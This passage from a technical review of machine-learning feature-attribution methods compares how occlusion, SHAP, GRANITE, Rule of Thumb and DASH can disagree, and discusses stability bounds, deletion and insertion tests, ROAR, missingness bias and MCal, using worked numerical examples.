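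When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. It is better to decide on the question first because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers.

A single method can also give conflicting results depending on its settings. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested occlusion on a network that maps floods from satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the hidden patches and tried five ways to fill them, including the lowest value in the image, patches from elsewhere and shuffled pixels. Some of the resulting importance maps contradicted each other. Part of the difficulty is that no filling is neutral. Smooth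 water looks dark on radar, so a patch filled with the lowest value may look like a flood instead of missing data.

### Interactions and dependence

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement among methods that mask features to two causes: how a method treats interactions, and whether it allows for dependence between features. Their example is

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

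Here x₁ has a standard normal distribution, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ is x₃ plus standard normal noise.

The score of x₁ depends on how the method treats the interaction between x₁ and x₂. If the method measures the effect of x₁ when no other feature is known, the score is 0, because x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. If it measures the effect when all the other features are known, the score is 3x₁x₂. The Shapley rule splits the interaction equally between the two features, so x₁ gets a score of 1.5x₁x₂.

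x₄ doesn't interact with anything, but it carries information about x₃. A method that draws x₃ independently gives x₄ a score of 2x₄. A method that uses the expected output given x₄ adds the expected value of x₃, which is tanh(x₄). When x₄ is 1, the two scores are 2 and 2.76.

Each kind of disagreement disappears in certain regions. Where x₂ is 1, the first term is just 3x₁, and all three ways of treating interactions give 3x₁. Where x₃ is 1, knowing x₄ adds no information about x₃. GRANITE looks for such regions by growing a small decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the difference between two explanations.

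Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bike rentals with three types of model and four pairs of explanations. A single split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement. Three levels of splits, which make at most eight regions, left 2% to 16%. Separating working days from other days was one of the most useful splits, because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are commuting.

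The framework doesn't include slopes, so it misses another cause of disagreement, the distance between the baseline and the input. The model at the start of this section has no interactions, and any masking method with the baseline (0, 0) gives contributions of 1 and 4, yet the slopes rank the features in the opposite order. If the reference inputs all had x₂ above 4, the contribution of x₂ would be zero, like its slope. But GRANITE would not split there, because the methods it compares already agree.

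### Importance as predictive value

Most of the definitions so far concern what the model does when its inputs change. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, define importance by prediction instead: a feature is important if knowing its value helps someone guess the model's output. They fit

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ f_j(x_j) over the known features)

where C(x) is the model's output and G is the best guess when no features are known. F is a sigmoid for classification and does nothing for regression. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so the sum has to give a reasonable estimate whichever features are known. The score of feature j is f_j(x_j).

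As with DFAX, a feature that the model never uses can get a high score. Return to the bank that records income twice, from payslips and from tax returns, and suppose that its model simply outputs the payslip figure. Let m be the applicant's income minus the average. If the method hides each figure half the time, the two figures get the same score, s × m, because they are equally informative. The squared errors, in units of m², are

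- 1 when both figures are hidden
- (1 − s)² when only one is known, which can happen in two ways
- (1 − 2s)² when both are known.

The total is smallest at s = ⅔. The tax figure therefore scores ⅔m, the same as the payslip figure, even though changing it would not affect the output. This score is right for someone who wants to predict the bank's decisions, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision about her.

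The two kinds of importance can differ in sign. A random forest gave a 30-year-old woman a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Rule of Thumb and SHAP both ranked her glucose level first, but her age lowered the estimate according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP. Both can be right if people of that age tend to have other values that lower the prediction.

Like DFAX, Rule of Thumb needs only a table of inputs and outputs. By default, SHAP makes 500 extra calls to the model for each explanation and LIME makes 5,000, which is expensive for a commercial language model. Rule of Thumb can also score facts that the model never received, such as an applicant's race, which can help an auditor check whether the decisions are associated with them.

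Rawal and colleagues also took a model that predicts the outcomes of legal appeals and compared explanations of its predictions with the passages human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. Like Focus-LIME's overlap with the lawyers' marks, these scores measure only how well the explanations agree with people.

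### Equally good models with different rankings

The disagreement can also come from the choice of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared the models' SHAP feature rankings for inputs where all five made the same yes/no prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, and in 76.8% the top three features weren't the same. The correlation averaged 0.68 between pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

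In one example, among defendants whom both models classified as high-risk, prior convictions ranked first for XGBoost and age ranked first for the logistic regression. Each explanation can be right about its own model, because two models that make the same decision can respond differently to the same features.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that they are strongly correlated. They consider three properties of a ranking:

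- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to the output, so "total" is a clearer word for it here.

The proof needs two good models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one of the bank's models uses only the payslip figure and another uses only the tax figure. They make the same prediction for every real customer.

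1. A total ranking must put one figure first. Suppose it is the payslip figure.
2. A stable ranking must then put the payslip figure first for the second model too.
3. The second model uses only the tax figure, so a faithful ranking must put the tax figure first. This contradicts step 2.

If the ranking had put the tax figure first, the first model would have caused the same contradiction.

Collinearity matters only because it supplies the two models. If a good model relies more on one of two interchangeable features, swapping those features wherever the model uses them gives a new model that predicts equally well but ranks the two in the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues were considering scores for a whole model, such as the average size of its SHAP values, but the proof doesn't depend on that, so it also holds for scores at a single input.

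Their remedy is to give up the total ranking and allow ties. The method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's scores across them. Suppose the gap between two features' scores has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models. With M models, the averaged gap has a standard error of σ/√M. They recommend

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

which keeps the probability of getting the order wrong to about 5%. If the average gap is a quarter of its standard deviation, this takes 44 models. If the features are truly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough. The averages will still differ slightly by chance, so the method also needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unstable when the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

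Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For one pair of features in breast cancer data, two retrained models disagreed about the order 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, Thackshanaramana found that XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had identical rankings. This is probably because XGBoost by default uses every row and column for every tree, so the seed changes nothing. Caraker and colleagues' argument relies on random sampling or random tie-breaking during training.

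The formula for the size of the effect is less reliable than the theorem. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that boosted trees will split on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

An average over models also doesn't show which features matter to one particular model near a given input. If the deployed model uses only the payslip figure, an applicant who is told that the two figures are tied in importance is misinformed about the model that refused her. Her ranking should change when the model does. Averaging makes more sense for a scientist who uses models to learn about the data rather than about any one model.

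### Measures of stability

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, separate stability under changes to the input from stability under changes to the model. Let z be an input near x, and let L be the steepest slope of f anywhere. For occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed baseline, their results imply

size of φ(x, f) − φ(z, f) ≤ 2√d × L × distance from x to z

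When the model changes instead, occlusion scores, like Shapley values, change by at most 2√d times the largest gap between the two models' outputs over all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones. If the method fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, only the gap over realistic inputs matters, so a developer can't change the scores by altering the model where no real data occur. But the scores may then change quickly with the input if the likely values of the missing features do.

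Slopes have no such guarantees. In the model at the start of this section, the slope of x₂ drops from 1 to 0 as x₂ passes 4, while its contribution hardly changes. Researchers usually measure stability as the largest change in the scores within a small distance of x, or as the ratio of that change to the distance. By either measure, the contributions are more stable than the slopes here. But the drop in the slope is correct, because the output stops responding to x₂ at that point. A method can also be perfectly stable without being useful, for example by giving every input the same scores.

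Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of dividing one continuous feature into bins while keeping the classifier the same. SHAP's scores changed more than LIME's, although LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when it explained the same input repeatedly. Depending on the test, between 45% and 94% of inputs had a large change in their SHAP scores without any change in the predicted class. The rankings barely changed, with a median correlation above 0.979 and the same top three features, so a user who read only those three would not have noticed a difference.

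Results for one network may not carry over to another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) gives the example of XRAI, an attribution method for images. In a study of chest X-rays, XRAI was the most repeatable method on one network but performed differently on a second.

### Tests of the chosen features

A method's choice of features is usually tested by changing them and recording the output. Each test favours the definition that it resembles.

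| Test | Definition it favours |
|---|---|
| Deletion: blank out the top features | Contributions and necessary sets |
| Insertion: keep only the top features | Contributions and baseline sufficient sets |
| Infidelity, with small random changes | Slopes |
| Infidelity, with features removed | Contributions |
| Fix the chosen set and vary the rest within a radius | Guaranteed sufficient sets |
| Remove the top features from the data and retrain | Predictive value |
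| Compare with known answers | The definition behind the answers |

A deletion test blanks out features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output. A small area under the curve counts as good, because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds features in the same order, and a large area counts as good.

For the model at the start of this section, with 0 as the blank value, removing x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 4, and removing x₂ lowers it from 5 to 1. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 1, and keeping only x₂ gives 4. x₂ therefore ranks above x₁ on both tests. It has the larger contribution but no local importance at radius 0.5.

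The insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting results when features repeat each other. If two passages state the same fact, a list that starts with one of them does well at insertion, but it must put both near the top to do well at deletion.

Infidelity measures how well the scores predict changes in the output. In the form from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, it is

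infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input and a low value is good. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to six language models. It alters a prompt and compares the change in the model's score with the change that the attributions predict, often by adding up the scores of the altered tokens.

For the two-feature model, which definition does best depends entirely on how the test changes the input. The next table uses two versions of the test. One removes x₁, x₂ or both, with equal probability, and predicts the fall in output by adding up the scores of the removed features. The other adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

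| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Infidelity, removal | Infidelity, small noise |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes: 5 and 0 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Contributions: 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.32 |
| No importance: 0 and 0 | 14 | 0.25 |

With small noise, the contributions do worse than scores of zero, partly because of their units. The noise test needs scores in points per unit of the feature, but contributions are in points. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives 5 and 0.4, which lowers the infidelity to 0.0016. A benchmark that skips this conversion will make contributions look worse than they are, even for local questions.

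Han and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments on trained networks. A test of local importance should therefore use changes from the neighbourhood of interest.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building a model whose important features they already know. But they still need a definition of importance to decide which features those are. If they count every feature the model uses, then x₂ is important in the two-feature model, and the slope is wrong because it gives x₂ zero. Lemhadri and colleagues used this kind of definition in most of their simulations of RbX.

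Another test is to make a known change and see whether the method finds it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with internal features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into simpler components. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 at finding the features behind inserted sentiment, but only 0.520 and 0.509 for deleted sentiment, even though a readout of the model registered the deletion correctly in 77% of cases. The proposed explanation is that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. If so, a list of low attribution scores doesn't mean that nothing changed.

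### Retraining and missingness bias

Another problem with deletion and insertion tests is that a model has rarely seen blanked-out inputs in training. Like Srinivas and Fleuret's CIFAR-100 test, ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with this by training a new model on data without the top-ranked features. A large fall in accuracy is evidence that the ranking is good. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods did no better than random rankings in the original ROAR experiments, and the methods' relative performance varied between datasets.

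The new model has been trained on inputs with blanks, but it is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the bank's model uses only the payslip figure, and an attribution correctly ranks that figure first. When that figure is removed, the new model can use the tax figure instead and be just as accurate. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR would count the correct ranking as a bad one.

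Without retraining, blanking out features can distort the model's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a network correctly finds a tumour. When black patches cover other parts of the scan, the network's answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A deletion test would treat the covered parts as important, but the network was responding to the black patches, so the change isn't evidence that it had relied on the tissue beneath them.

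This distortion is known as missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after blanking:

bias = Σ q(c) × log(q(c)/p(c)), summed over the classes c

Here p(c) is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for blanked inputs. The bias is zero if blanking leaves the shares unchanged. If the model splits the original inputs evenly between two classes, a bias of 0.17 (using natural logarithms) means that it assigns about 78% of the blanked inputs to one class.

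They tested a vision transformer on three medical image datasets, Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, and XGBoost on three medical tables. They blanked out up to 15 of every 16 image patches, and up to nine-tenths of the words or table columns. They then compared several remedies, including filling the blanks differently, retraining on blanked inputs, and changing the network to accept missing parts.

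Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its class scores z with a linear function, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a blanked input matches the original prediction for the full input. They fit a separate adjustment for each level of blanking because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

On one of the image datasets, the bias was 0.170 with no remedy, 0.150 with the modified network, 0.097 when the average colour replaced black, and 0.009 with MCal. Retraining left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027 on the three image datasets and about 0.006 on the tables, but 0.15 and 0.17 on the exam questions. On one table, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values raised the bias from 0.10 to 0.21, while MCal almost eliminated it. MCal often did better than retraining, though retraining did best on the brain scans. MCal also improved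 the explanations of the brain scans. When the model was given only the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, its confidence stayed closer to the original level with MCal than without it.

These results show that the skew towards one class is easy to remove. They are weaker evidence that the resulting scores are right, because the bias measure covers only the overall share of each class. A model that guessed at random on blanked inputs, but in the right proportions, would show no bias on this measure. MCal also learns to give the original answer whatever is missing, so its target is still "tumour" even when the blanks cover the tumour. The explanations it improves describe the adjusted model, which may respond differently from the original.

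### Good test results for unreadable maps

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) set out to show that a poor explanation could win the insertion and deletion tests. Their method, SHAPE, makes 6,000 random masks that each hide about nine-tenths of a photograph. It scores each pixel by the average change in the class probability when that pixel is hidden. Most of the maps are scattered blotches that people can't interpret, and they often highlight areas outside the object.

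The table compares SHAPE with Grad-CAM and RISE. Grad-CAM usually produces readable maps. RISE, like SHAPE, uses random masks, but it scores each pixel by what the network predicts when that pixel is visible.

| Network | Insertion: SHAPE, RISE, Grad-CAM | Deletion: SHAPE, RISE, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.771, 0.769, 0.684 | 0.104, 0.091, 0.223 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.844, 0.788, 0.687 | 0.088, 0.150, 0.174 |
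| VGG-16 | 0.731, 0.755, 0.614 | 0.101, 0.099, 0.118 |

SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on both tests for all three networks. It clearly beat RISE on ResNet-101 and roughly matched it on the other two. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that people still need to judge explanations themselves.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an unreadable map may accurately describe a network that relies on scattered pixels. The better objection, which also applied to SLOC, is that the method and the tests both hide parts of the image. A method could even search directly for the order of pixels that makes the output fall fastest. That order would get the best deletion score by design, even if it only listed the pixels whose blackening disrupts the network's output most. A high score is more convincing when the test changes the image in ways the method didn't use to compute its ranking.
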